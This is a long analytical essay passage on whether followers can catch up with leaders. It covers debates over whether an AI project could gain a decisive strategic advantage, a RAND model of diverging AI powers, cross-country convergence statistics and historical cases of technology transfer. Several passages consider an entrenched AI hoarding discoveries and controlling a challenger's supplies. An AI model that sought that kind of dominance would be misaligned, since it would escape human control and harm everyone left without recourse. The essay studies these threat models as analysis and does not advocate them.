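In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a three-year lead in AI might be enough to dominate the world. His argument depends on someone getting that far ahead, and the usual objection is that a single project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined to do so. Kokotajlo used a simple model to show why this isn't necessarily true.

In his model, projects discover ideas and choose whether to publish each one or keep it secret. Each project can use all the public ideas plus its own secrets. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, and the leading project has 100 secrets while its nearest rival has 10. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and the rival 1,010. The other projects may together discover far more than the leader does, but the leader can use everything they publish. If projects with more ideas make discoveries faster, the leader's store of secrets grows faster than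 its rival's, and the gap between them widens.

This works only if the leader can keep its secrets and pay its bills for several years. Kokotajlo expected AI to speed up research much more than leaks and spying, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same. He also noted that investors and parent companies were already willing to support AI projects that lost money. DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, was then losing about a billion dollars a year.

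One of Christiano's two main objections was about trade. In Kokotajlo's model a project can use only its own secrets and public knowledge, but real companies pay to use one another's private technology. A project that refuses to sell its technology has less money to buy other people's inventions and develop more of its own, so it should fall behind unless it is already a large part of the world economy.

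Christiano also objected that most progress in AI came from computing power, energy, data and other software, and less from rare insights that a project could keep to itself. A hoarder would have to buy most of these inputs from the rest of the world. To have more computing power than everyone else combined, it would already need to account for a large part of the world's spending.

Kokotajlo replied that refusing to sell would hurt a project in the long run but perhaps not within the few years that mattered. A government could also tax the whole booming economy and spend the money on a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated, but he remained sceptical about companies.

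Another commenter, Wei Dai, suggested a way around part of the trade objection. A company can sell the use of an invention without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine, so it can keep its secrets and still earn the money that Christiano said it would need. This seems right, but the company would still need chips and energy, and suppliers could refuse to sell them or charge high prices.

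Kokotajlo found the worst problem with the argument himself, and he thought none of his critics had noticed it. He explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage") that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose a leader has 300 secret ideas and the world publishes 100 new ideas a year. A rival that relies on published ideas would need three years to find as many as the leader has now. If research speeds up tenfold, the world publishes 1,000 ideas a year and the rival needs less than four months. If a tenth of the leader's new ideas are its own secrets and the rest are public, it adds about 111 secrets in the next year and has 411. Its lead in ideas has then grown by more than a third since the speed-up, but its lead in time has fallen from three years to about five months.

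Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If each relies on its own engine, the distance between them grows but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of their acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both equally, the distance grows slightly and the delay shrinks a lot.

This undermines the original argument because a leader can dominate the world only if its lead is long relative to the pace of progress. If faster progress reduces the lead required from thirty years to three, but also reduces the leader's actual lead from three years to four months, the leader is about as far from domination as before. Kokotajlo concludes that his argument was wrong, though he still believes that a thirty-year lead would have been enough during the Industrial Revolution. He also guesses that a single company doing 30 percent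 of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably dominate.

When a reader asked whether domination might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, Kokotajlo said it might and called his model "a bit janky". Nelson and Phelps's model has the same problem, because when the frontier advances faster, the follower trails by less time but is weaker relative to the leader. The correction is strong evidence that leads in time don't last through a period of widely shared progress, but weaker evidence that the follower would be safe.

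The correction also matters less if the leader does most of the research. An entrenched AI that made nearly all the world's discoveries and published none of them would be like the first car with no wind. If the challenger could progress as fast as the AI once had, its lag would stay about the same. With less computing power or worse access to materials, the challenger would fall further behind.

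### A model of two AI powers

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma of the research organization RAND, combines several of these effects in one model. The model has two groups of countries, a leader and a follower, and is set after AI becomes able to do any work that humans can. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which the leader's gains produce further gains, so that nothing the follower could realistically do would restore the balance in time to matter. Such an advantage doesn't by itself imply military control of the world.

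The model tracks gaps between the two groups in the quality of their technology (x), in how widely they have deployed AI (z) and in their computing hardware (h). It uses logarithms, so a gap of zero means parity and a constant gap means that the leader stays ahead by the same ratio. Leaving out the temporary head start that Sytsma gives the leader, the yearly changes are:

- technology gap: λₓ × x + β × (the smaller of z and h)
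- deployment gap: ρ × x + λ_z × z, minus τ × (z − h) whenever z is larger than h
- hardware gap: μ × y + λₕ × h, where y is the gap in income.

Each λ determines how a gap changes if nothing else affects it. A negative value means the gap shrinks, as when a follower copies the leader's technology. The other terms link the gaps to one another. Deploying AI more widely produces experience that improves the technology (β), better technology is worth deploying more widely (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). A shortage of hardware limits deployment (τ).

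Ignoring the links with deployment, the gap shrinks if λₓ is negative and grows if it is positive. If the leader's technology is initially 65 percent better and λₓ is −0.14, the gap halves about every five years and the leader is only 3 percent ahead after twenty. If λₓ is instead +0.1, the leader's technology is about 40 times better after twenty years. A positive value represents an intelligence explosion, in which better AI helps the leader build still better AI faster than the follower can copy it.

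Once the head start has ended, the gaps either eventually shrink to nothing or grow. When hardware is plentiful, they shrink only if λₓ + λ_z is negative and λₓ × λ_z is greater than β × ρ. For example, if both λs are −0.2, their product is 0.04. With β and ρ both at 0.1, β × ρ is 0.01 and the follower catches up. With both at 0.3, β × ρ is 0.09 and the gap grows, even though the follower copies the leader's technology just as fast as before. So the leader can keep widening its lead without an intelligence explosion if deployment and technology strengthen each other enough.

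A shortage of hardware slows the leader's deployment but may not keep the follower from falling further behind. The leader can spend its higher income on chips and data centres, use them to improve its technology, and earn still more. Slow investment in other kinds of capital mostly just delays the outcome.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. About 21 percent were in the regime where the gaps close. In about 51 percent, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within twenty years. The remaining 28 percent or so were in the regime where the gaps grow, but the leader's income ended on average only about 30 percent above the follower's. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how many simulations converged.

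These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for his parameters, so they are not probabilities of real outcomes. He drew λₓ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means about 62 percent of the simulations assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. His ranges for the other parameters ensure that the gap grows in nearly all of those simulations. The upper limit of 0.50 for λₓ comes from estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress, combined with his assumption that a quarter of the resulting advantage would not spread to the follower. There is little evidence for that fraction.

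About 1,500 of the simulations had a negative λₓ, meaning there was no intelligence explosion, and the follower caught up in more than half of them. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 reached a hundredfold income gap, nearly all because the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware. Followers therefore did better without an intelligence explosion than in the simulations overall, but this doesn't help to determine whether one will happen.

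The model also keeps the λs constant, so a follower ten times behind closes the same proportion of the logarithmic gap as one only slightly behind. Sytsma acknowledges that catch-up might get stronger as the gap grows. If so, fewer simulations would diverge, and some gaps that grow forever in the current model would settle at a very large but finite size. Catch-up gets stronger with distance in Nelson and Phelps's model, but in Benhabib and Spiegel's it reaches a limit. Nobody has measured which model fits AI better, and data on national economies since 1960 are a poor substitute.

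### Intervening late

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. He took the simulations that had reached a hundredfold gap and reran them from the fivefold point with one of two policies.

"Full-stack denial" combines strict controls on advanced chips with measures to stop the leader from building more hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses measures such as technical standards and limits on government purchases to make it harder for the leader to sell and deploy its AI abroad. He tried weak, medium and strong versions of each. The table gives the share of simulations in which the policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year twenty.

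| | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion, denial | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Intelligence explosion, containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| No explosion, denial | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| No explosion, containment | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

In the intelligence-explosion cases where denial failed, even strong denial delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average. Denial worked better when it began before the leader was five times richer, and strong denial then succeeded in about a quarter of intelligence-explosion cases.

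Late denial rarely stopped an intelligence explosion, partly because the policies Sytsma gave the follower were weak. The medium policy lowers λₓ by 0.04 and the strong one by 0.06, while the explosions had values of up to 0.50, so either policy can rarely turn a positive λₓ negative. Late denial worked much better without an explosion, but that result comes from only about 80 simulations, in all of which the leader's advantage had grown unusually quickly for a simulation without an explosion.

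Both policies work by slowing the leader down. To use them, the follower needs some control over the leader's chips, supply chains or foreign customers, and has to keep it for the rest of the twenty years. The leader never retaliates in the model. Sytsma also leaves out misaligned AI and loss of human control, so his leader is a group of countries that can refuse to trade but doesn't bomb the follower's data centres. An aligned AI trying to catch up with an entrenched one would probably have much less control over the entrenched AI's supplies, and the entrenched AI might have a great deal of control over the challenger's.

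## What growth statistics show about catching up

In Nelson and Phelps's model, a follower always settles at a stable distance behind the leader, while in Benhabib and Spiegel's it may fall behind forever. Economists can check which outcome is more common using national income figures, which they have studied intensively since the 1980s. They have changed their minds several times about whether poor countries are catching up, most recently in 2026.

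### How economists test for convergence

The basic test asks whether countries that start poorer grow faster. A researcher takes each country's average growth over some period (g) and its income per person at the start (y), and fits a line through the points:

g = α + λ × ln(y)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the slope λ is negative, poorer countries tended to grow faster. This is called unconditional convergence because the test ignores every other difference between the countries. *Beta and Sigma Convergence Across Countries* applies the equation to 84 countries, leaving out oil producers and very small states. Richer countries grew faster between 1960 and 2000, but poorer ones grew faster between 2000 and 2019.

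Suppose that λ is −0.7, with growth measured in percent a year. One country has an income of $40,000 per person and another has $10,000. The ratio of their incomes is 4, and its natural logarithm is 1.39, so we would expect the poorer country to grow about 1 percentage point faster (0.7 × 1.39). This advantage shrinks as the gap does. The poorer country would need about a century to go from a quarter of the richer one's income to half. If the richer country grew at 1.5 percent a year, the time lag would fall from 93 years to 47 over that century, but the difference in dollars would almost triple, from $30,000 to about $87,000.

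A second test measures how spread out incomes are across countries. The two tests can give different results, because wars and slumps may push countries' incomes further apart even while poorer countries tend to grow faster. *Growth, Interrupted* (Imam and Temple, 2025) cites an estimate that the spread of incomes across 100 countries grew by about 35 percent between 1960 and the late 1990s and then fell slightly.

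### Choosing the winners

The modern debate began with William Baumol's *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare* (1986). Baumol used Angus Maddison's figures for sixteen industrial countries, the same group that Abramovitz studied, and compared their productivity in 1870 with their growth up to 1979. The less productive countries had grown faster, and productivity in 1870 accounted for 88 percent of the variation in growth. But Baumol saw little sign that the poorest countries belonged to what he called the "convergence club".

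J. Bradford De Long replied in a 1988 comment that much of the result came from the bias Abramovitz had warned about in this group of countries. A country that was poor in 1870 could get into the group only by growing fast.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Three countries start with an income of 4 and three with an income of 1. In each group, one country doubles its income over a century, one quadruples it and one multiplies it by sixteen, so starting income has no effect on growth. A historian who studies only the countries that end with an income of at least 8 would include all three rich starters but only the fastest-growing poor one. In this sample the poor starter grew sixteenfold and the rich starters about sevenfold on average, which looks like convergence.

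De Long therefore chose countries that were at least as rich as Finland in 1870. This meant dropping Japan and adding Argentina, Chile, East Germany, Ireland, New Zealand, Portugal and Spain. In Baumol's sample, the slope for income per person from 1870 to 1979 was about −1, so the initial gaps had on average disappeared by the end. In De Long's sample it was −0.57, so a little over half of the gap had disappeared.

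Even that may be too high. If a historian underestimates a country's income in 1870, the country will seem to have started poorer and grown faster than it did. De Long showed that fairly modest errors of this kind could account for the remaining convergence.

The familiar examples of technological catch-up are also a selected sample. To estimate how often followers succeed, a historian would have to start with everyone who was behind at a given date, including countries that nobody now thinks of as having competed.

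### Long-run divergence and conditional convergence

Economists found convergence among rich countries, but not when they included poorer ones. Lant Pritchett's *Divergence, Big Time* (1997) compared the richest and poorest countries since 1870. Most poor countries have no income figures that old, so Pritchett estimated the lowest income people could survive on, about $250 a year in 1985 prices. If no country was poorer than that, the richest country in 1870 was at most about nine times as rich as the poorest. By 1990, the richest country was about 45 times as rich as the poorest. This is strong evidence of divergence because it relies on the minimum income needed to survive, not on guesses about each poor country's history.

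Robert Barro's *Economic Growth in a Cross Section of Countries* (1991) covered 98 countries from 1960 to 1985. Growth had almost no correlation with starting income (0.09). But among countries with similar schooling and certain other features, the poorer ones grew faster, a pattern called conditional convergence. Barro, Xavier Sala-i-Martin and others later found that the gap typically closes by roughly 2 percent a year, which halves it in about 35 years.

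This gap, however, is between a country's current income and the level that its own schooling, investment and policies would eventually support, not between its income and the leader's. If that level is a tenth of American income, a country that reaches it has converged completely in the conditional sense but is still 90 percent below the United States.

Abramovitz's idea of social capability offers an explanation. He thought a country has the best prospects when it is technologically backward but socially advanced. West Germany and Japan fit this description after 1945. Their productivity was far below the American level, but they had engineers, schools, experienced managers and large firms. Many of the countries in Barro's sample were at least as far behind in technology and had much less social capability.

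Anyone can credit a successful country with social capability in hindsight. Growth regressions partly fix this problem, because a researcher has to choose measures such as school enrolment before seeing which countries the equation fits. But these measures are crude, since years of schooling don't show whether a country can run a steelworks. A researcher who tries enough measures will also find some that fit by chance.

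### Convergence after 1990

Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, repeated the old tests with 25 more years of data and found a trend towards unconditional convergence since 1990, with actual convergence since 2000. Incomes diverged at 0.5 percent a year between 1985 and 1995, but converged at 0.7 percent a year (the slope in the worked example above) between 2005 and 2015. Growth had sped up in poorer countries and slowed at the frontier.

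Slower growth at the frontier complicates the good news about catching up. If the leader slows down, a follower can narrow the gap without improving its own performance. *Convergence from Above* (Imam, 2026) deals with this kind of catch-up.

Kremer and colleagues also looked at why unconditional convergence had moved closer to conditional convergence. Suppose the slope of growth on income is −2 with everything else equal. If richer countries also have better institutions, and these add 2 to the slope, the two effects cancel and no convergence is visible. If institutions come to matter only half as much for growth, they add 1, and the slope becomes −1. Kremer and colleagues found that the link with growth had weakened substantially in this way for many policies, institutions and cultural traits, but had remained stable for investment, population growth and education. Poor countries had also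 adopted many of the policies and institutions associated with higher income.

Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, agreed that poor countries had been catching up slowly since the mid-1990s, but attributed this mainly to faster growth in those countries rather than a slowdown in rich ones. They had made the same case without regressions in a post for the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Of the 43 countries the World Bank classed as low-income in 1990, 65 percent had since grown faster than the high-income average, as had 82 percent of the 62 middle-income countries.

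Some economists were doubtful from the start. *It's too soon for optimism about convergence*, a VoxEU reply to an earlier version of the argument, described the convergence as weak and covering a very short period with unusual booms and slumps.

The doubters now look right about the poorest countries. In *We Were Wrong About Convergence* (2026), Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian revisit their earlier conclusion and say that poor countries are falling behind again. One explanation is that China's building boom had raised the prices of copper, oil, soybeans and other commodities, and that growth in the countries selling them collapsed when Chinese demand slowed in the mid-2010s. This can't be the full explanation, because Kremer and colleagues still found convergence after removing resource-rich countries. But where higher commodity prices did raise a country's growth, the country had not necessarily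 learned to make anything new.

Forecasts from June 2026 are consistent with this. The World Bank expected the world economy to grow 2.5 percent in 2026, which *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes as the weakest growth outside a recession in nearly twenty years. *The Two Exceptions*, a thesythesis.ai blog post on the same World Bank report, says that by 2028 developing economies other than China and India will together have gone almost a decade without narrowing their income gap with advanced economies.

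The two exceptions, China and India, contain over a third of the world's people. Tabarrok (2026), in *India is on the Move*, calculates that India's income per person in 2025 was the same as China's in late 2009, a lag of about 15 years. Basis Point Insight's *Global Economic Convergence Is Stalling* reports that China's income per person rose from 29.2 to 33.5 percent of the American level between 2021 and 2026, and projects that it will pass 40 percent by the early to mid-2030s if the trend continues. *Neoclassical China* projects only about 38 percent around the year 2100, because China's catch-up in total factor productivity has slowed sharply and its population is shrinking. The projections differ mainly because the first extends the recent rise in income and the second extends the recent slowdown in productivity, but even the first leaves China far below the American level.

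### Acemoglu and Molina's reanalysis

Acemoglu and Molina's *Comment* (2022) argues that the apparent turn towards convergence came from a flaw in the test. Suppose that, for reasons such as geography or law, one country tends towards a high income and another towards a low one. Once both have reached their usual levels, they grow at the same rate. The standard regression then gives a slope of zero, even if each country would recover quickly from a shock.

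Their remedy is to give every country a "fixed effect", a separate constant for its permanent characteristics. They also let the speed of convergence vary between countries. With the data that Kremer and colleagues used in their first draft, the standard regression for the whole period gives a slope of almost exactly zero. With fixed effects, more than 88 percent of countries converge, and the median country closes about 4 percent of its gap each year. The speeds show no clear trend across decades.

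The table compares the three speeds for a country that starts at a quarter of the level it is converging on.

| Speed per year | Estimate | Years to close half the gap (in logarithms) | Share of that level after 50 years | Level it is converging on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Kremer and colleagues, 2005–2015 | 99 | 38% | The same for all countries |
| 2% | Barro and others | 35 | 60% | Set by schooling, investment and policies |
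| 4% | Acemoglu and Molina, median country | 17 | 83% | The country's own usual path |

The speed is higher in each row partly because the income level countries are converging to is easier to reach. A country that always returns to a tenth of American income after a bad harvest would therefore count as converging, so Acemoglu and Molina's 88 percent is not the share of countries catching up with the United States.

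Statistical bias is another reason to discount the 88 percent. Estimating a separate constant and speed of convergence for each country from about 46 years of data tends to show convergence even when there is none. A country whose relative income wandered at random would usually seem to be returning to some normal level. Acemoglu and Molina themselves urge caution about fixed effects estimated over limited periods.

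Kremer and colleagues objected that a country's fixed effect in one decade hardly predicted its fixed effect in the next, so it could not reflect anything permanent. Acemoglu and Molina repeated the test and found correlations above 0.95. If they are right, most countries have a persistent place in the world economy. They also dispute the claim that institutions have become less important. By their estimate, a lasting change to democracy raises income per person by about 20 percent after 25 years, and this effect has not declined.

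The unconditional test has faults as a guide to causes, but it is still the more useful one for questions about followers and leaders. A challenger needs to know whether it will reach the leader's level, not just whether it will return to its own normal level.

### Wars and debt crises

Imam and Temple criticize both approaches for treating a civil war or a national bankruptcy as a brief disturbance on the way to a country's long-run level. They group countries by relative income and by whether each is in a major crisis, such as a war or a debt crisis. They estimate how likely a country is to move from each group to another over the next few years, which lets its chances of rising or falling change completely when a crisis begins.

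They find that crises are more common and last longer in poorer countries, which helps explain why these countries stay poor. Fewer and shorter crises also contributed to the faster convergence of the early 2000s. This fits with data from Patel and colleagues, cited by the Center for Global Development, showing that 42 percent of low-income countries had negative average growth in the 1980s but only 16 percent did in the 2000s and 2010s.

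An invented example shows how much interruptions can matter. Suppose a country has a quarter of the leader's income. At a convergence speed of 2 percent, it gains 2.8 percent on the leader in each peaceful year. If it loses 5 percent in each crisis year, and is in crisis more than about a third of the time, it makes no progress.

This is the closest the growth literature comes to the sixth condition, freedom from attack. It suggests that followers catch up in large part by going long stretches without disaster. But poverty also makes wars and debt crises more likely, which explains some of the association. In most of these crises, nobody was trying to keep the country behind the frontier. An attacker with that aim could strike at the worst moment, and attack again whenever the country recovered.

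### Income is a poor measure of technology

The statistics measure income, which depends on much more than technology. Schoellman's *Accounting for Cross-Country Income Differences Revisited* attributes 55 to 70 percent of the differences in output per worker to the amount and quality of labour and capital, mostly to people's skills. Older methods put this share at 30 percent. The rest of the differences are attributed to total factor productivity (TFP), which includes things like management quality as well as technology.

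A country can therefore grow richer by building more and educating more people while remaining just as far behind in TFP. Imam and Temple's earlier work suggests that capital and schooling in poor countries have been converging with those in rich ones, but that their relative TFP has not improved. Comparing TFP somewhat understates the followers' technological progress, because much new technology arrives inside machines, which economists count as capital.

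Income per person is an even worse guide to strategic capability. If American income had grown at 2 percent a year, China, at 33.5 percent of the American level, would be about 55 years behind, but its satellites and missiles are not that far behind. Luxembourg is richer per person than the United States but is not its strategic rival. Average income matters little when a government can put its best engineers and a large share of its budget into a few projects, as the Soviet Union did with its bomb. *Growing Pains* (Pande and Enevoldsen, 2021) points out that convergence between countries came with rising inequality within them, so the average is also a poor guide to what the best-equipped part of a country can do.

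A single determined project might therefore catch up quickly even if incomes converge slowly. Fast convergence wouldn't show that such a project was likely to succeed, since about a third of the low-income countries failed to outgrow the rich ones even in the favourable decades after 1990.

Finally, most of the followers in these studies could trade with the leader, and the leader actively helped some of the most successful. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Convergence* (2026), argues that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan industrialized with American military protection, aid, capital, technology and customers. Washington also tolerated their trade barriers because it wanted strong allies in the Cold War. Liu thinks today's poor countries will find it harder to catch up because governments increasingly restrict trade and technology for security reasons. In the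 model of *Neoclassical Growth in an Interdependent World*, barriers to trade and investment affect both how fast a country grows and the level it eventually reaches.

Even countries that lost this kind of access could usually buy machines from someone else. A challenger to an entrenched AI might have no other supplier, and the growth statistics include no country in that position.

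## Natural experiments on access to foreign knowledge

Growth statistics can't easily separate the effect of access to knowledge from the effects of other things successful followers tend to have, such as good schools and heavy investment. A natural experiment sometimes can, if the followers whose access changed were otherwise like those whose access stayed the same.

Researchers don't assign the groups in a natural experiment, so they have to argue that the groups were alike. That argument is stronger for the Chinese steel plants that got Soviet training in the 1950s, because their selection depended partly on fires and slow translators and was close to random. It is weaker for East German espionage, because the secret police chose what to steal from the West.

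### Technical books in Meiji Japan

Japan opened to Western trade in 1858 and got a modernizing government in 1868, at the start of the Meiji period. Manufactured goods remained about a quarter of its exports from 1868 to 1883, then rose to roughly 60 percent by 1896.

Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, argue that a lack of technical texts had held back Japanese entrepreneurs. They study codification, which means putting practical knowledge into a form that people can use without meeting the person who has it, such as a manual on running a cotton mill.

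To measure codification, they counted technical books in library catalogues for 33 languages. They included books on industry, applied science, technology, commerce and agriculture, but not pure science or medicine. In 1870, 84 percent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who could read only Arabic had 71. Japanese readers were not much better off until the 1880s, when the number of Japanese technical books in the national library rose from 706 to 2,823, more than any European language except English and French had in 1870.

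Translation was difficult because Japanese had no words for things like the steam engine and the telegraph. A German could guess what an English writer meant by "telegraph", but Japanese translators had to invent a word and agree on it. The government set up an office for this, the Institute of Barbarian Books, whose staff produced an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862 and a much larger one, with more technical vocabulary, in 1871. "Telegraph" became *denshin*, from the Chinese characters for "electric" and "message", which educated Japanese already knew. The number of new words entering Japanese each year rose from about 100 before the 1860s to more than 1,000 after the second dictionary.

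The state also paid for much of the translation. Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations that rivals could paraphrase. Of the translators of technical books between 1870 and 1885 whom Juhász and colleagues could identify, 74 percent worked for the government.

The founding of Japan's first modern cotton mill illustrates what learning was like without dictionaries. A Japanese lord had an English book on cotton spinning, but his technical adviser read only Dutch. The lord sent the book to Nagasaki for translation into Dutch, which took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the adviser was hired.

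### Industries with more to learn

Exports surged soon after the surge in books, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the books caused the export growth. Juhász and colleagues therefore compared industries. If the books mattered, the industries with the most to learn from them should have grown fastest.

They needed a measure of how much each industry could learn, and built one from word counts. They collected 460 technical books in English, covering industries from butter to telephones, and summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. For each industry they then calculated:

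relevance = (P · M) / (|P| × |M|)

Here P lists how often each word or two-word phrase appears in the patents, and M does the same for the industry's manuals. Words that appear in every kind of text count for less. P · M multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and |P| and |M| correct for the length of the texts.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three words: "spindle", "shaft" and "smoke". They appear 4, 3 and 0 times in the patents, 3, 4 and 0 times in a spinning manual, and 0, 3 and 4 times in a charcoal manual. The spinning manual scores 24/25, or 0.96, and the charcoal manual 9/25, or 0.36. The real scores were much lower, from 0.007 for lead to 0.146 for textile yarn, because the real vocabulary was much larger.

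The measure doesn't depend on which books the Japanese chose to translate. This matters because the government might have favoured industries that were going to do well anyway.

Juhász and colleagues compared these scores with export growth between the early 1880s and the years just before 1910, in Japan and 36 other countries and colonies. The table shows how much faster exports grew in an industry whose relevance score was one standard deviation higher.

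| Region | Difference in yearly export growth |
|---|---|
| Japan | +12.1 percentage points |
| Regions speaking English, French, German or Italian | about +0.8 points |
| All other regions | −7.0 points |

In regions without many technical books, exports shifted away from the industries that British inventions had transformed, while Japan's exports shifted toward them. The effect in Japan was far larger than in regions that had always had such books, which Juhász and colleagues attribute to Japan having more left to learn as a latecomer.

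Twelve points a year is a huge difference, but many of these exports started from almost nothing. The effect on productivity was 1.2 points a year, which would make an industry about 35 percent more productive than a less relevant one after 25 years. (There were no direct figures for productivity in most industries, so this estimate comes from patterns of trade.)

The timing is the best evidence that something changed inside Japan. Between 1875 and 1880, the industries with the most to learn from Britain grew more slowly than the others, just as they did in other poor regions. By 1890 this disadvantage had disappeared, and by 1895 they were clearly growing faster. This was 37 years after the opening to trade and 27 years after the change of government, so neither explains the reversal well. Using later British patents or American ones gives nearly the same result for the whole period.

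Schooling is harder to rule out as an explanation. The share of boys in elementary school rose from 40 percent in 1874 to 91 percent in 1890, and the government hired 2,400 foreigners to teach and advise. A spinning mill needs literate workers and trained engineers more than a charcoal burner does, so schooling and foreign advice could have helped the same industries as the books at about the same time. Juhász and colleagues themselves consider education necessary for using the books. The study is therefore good evidence that readable knowledge and people able to read it together helped industries grow, but weaker evidence that the books alone did. The relevance score also explains only about 11 percent of the variation in growth among Japanese industries.

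They conclude that easy access to technical knowledge, which usually meant access in one's own language, was necessary but not sufficient for industrializing in this period. China is a clear example of why it was not sufficient. It went from about 1,000 technical books in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, yet its income per person in 1961 was barely higher than in 1950, largely because of Mao Zedong's policies. Necessity is harder to establish because a country might find a substitute, as Gerschenkron's latecomers did for missing capital. For instance, it could teach its engineers a foreign language, and Japan's own Imperial College of Engineering taught in English.

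Britain, which had earlier banned exports of textile machinery, did not try to stop any of this. Large Japanese mills taught their workers mainly from translated catalogues and instructions issued by Platt Brothers, a British maker of spinning machines.

### East German industrial espionage

During the Cold War, Western governments restricted sales of technology to communist countries, which stole some of what they couldn't buy. The most famous thefts helped the Soviet atomic bomb project, but East Germany's spying on civilian industry is easier to study statistically because the records are so detailed.

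The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, kept a database of everything its foreign informants sent home. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses this database to estimate what the spying was worth. BSE's *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary of an earlier draft, puts the total at 189,725 pieces of information between 1970 and 1989. Each entry has a date, the source's code name and keywords describing the contents. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign each piece to one or more industries. Computers, electronics and office equipment received the most.

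They then compared each East German industry with the same industry in West Germany to see whether the gap in total factor productivity (TFP) narrowed more in industries that received more information relative to their output. This comparison removes the effects of anything that hit all East German industries equally, such as a bad year for the planned economy. They also checked whether differences in research spending or foreign trade could explain the results.

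The productivity gap between East and West Germany narrowed more where East German spies had sent more information. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the espionage, the ratio of East to West German total factor productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War.

That still left East Germany far behind. According to ITIF (2020), a think tank on technology policy, West Germany was by then 3.6 times as productive as East Germany, which puts the East at about 28 percent of the Western level. If that level had been 13.3 percent lower, at about 24 percent, the West would have been 4.2 times as productive. The calculation is rough, because the 3.6 figure comes from a 2017 draft, but it suggests that two decades of spying closed only about a tenth of the gap, measured in logarithms.

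Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality pieces of information. A follower therefore doesn't need to steal everything, but it has to recognize the valuable documents among tens of thousands of others. A leader could also make a follower's spying much less useful by protecting a few secrets well, if it knew which ones mattered.

The gains were also larger in industries where East Germany was already close to the Western frontier. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the advantages of backwardness, in which whoever is furthest behind has the most to gain from copying. It fits better with Cohen and Levinthal's view that people need related knowledge to use new knowledge. An engineer who already builds decent computers can do more with a stolen chip design than one who doesn't. In Nelson and Phelps's formula, industries near the frontier may have had a higher f, the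 share of the gap that a follower closes each year, which could outweigh their smaller gap.

One weakness of the study as a natural experiment is that the Stasi had some control over where it sent its informants, and may have favoured industries in which the government was about to invest heavily. Those industries might have improved even without stolen information. Controlling for research spending reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

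East Germany may also have been unusually good at using what it stole. Its engineers could read West German documents without a translation, an advantage the Japanese of the 1860s lacked. But a planned economy under embargo may have struggled to get the parts for stolen designs. BSE's summary cites the planned economy, the embargo and later changes in spying technology as reasons for caution about applying the results elsewhere.

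### French cotton spinning behind the blockade

Contact with a leader can hurt a follower as well as help it, because the leader's products may put the follower's factories out of business before their owners have learned to run them. The usual remedy is to tax or ban imports until the new industry can compete, which economists call infant-industry protection. Its effects are hard to test because governments choose which industries to protect, often for political reasons.

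In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász (2018) studied the Napoleonic Wars of 1803 to 1815, when France and Britain disrupted each other's trade. The disruption protected some parts of the French Empire from British goods much more than others, for reasons unrelated to their own cotton industries. Juhász found that the better-protected regions expanded mechanized cotton spinning more.

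Regions that had built more spinning capacity because of the blockade still had more mechanized spinning decades later. They also had higher industrial value added per person (output minus the cost of materials) until the second half of the nineteenth century, but not after that. In an earlier version of the study, Juhász (2014) also found that France and Belgium, both formerly part of the Empire, had larger cotton-spinning industries in 1850 than Continental countries that had not been protected from British trade.

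A few years of protection could matter this much because machines were not productive straight away. *Technology adoption and productivity growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2024) found that productivity in individual French mills was low at first and varied widely between them. Owners had to learn by trial and error how to organize production around the new machines. If British competitors had bankrupted a mill in its second year, its owner would not have had time to finish learning this.

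The blockade gave French spinners a chance to gain experience that the British would have gained under free trade, as the leading country does in the model of Brezis and colleagues.

The study compares French regions with one another, so it doesn't show that any of them caught up with Britain. Nor does it show that a follower is better off without foreign knowledge, because the regions were using a technology that others had already developed, and the blockade protected them mainly from competition. Juhász warned in an interview with the American Economic Association that companies now move technology and people between countries much more easily, so followers may be able to reach the frontier without such protection.

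### Soviet machines and Soviet training in China

A follower that imports a machine also needs people who know how to use it. The two usually arrive together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) separates their effects by using the fact that Soviet aid to China ended chaotically.

In the 1950s, the Soviet Union agreed to help China build large industrial complexes known as the 156 Projects, although the final number was 139. Their total value was about 46 percent of China's GDP in 1949. Twenty of the complexes made steel. They contained 304 plants, each a copy of a Soviet one. Each plant was supposed to get the best Soviet machinery, along with Soviet experts who would stay for about three years to train its engineers, supervisors and technicians.

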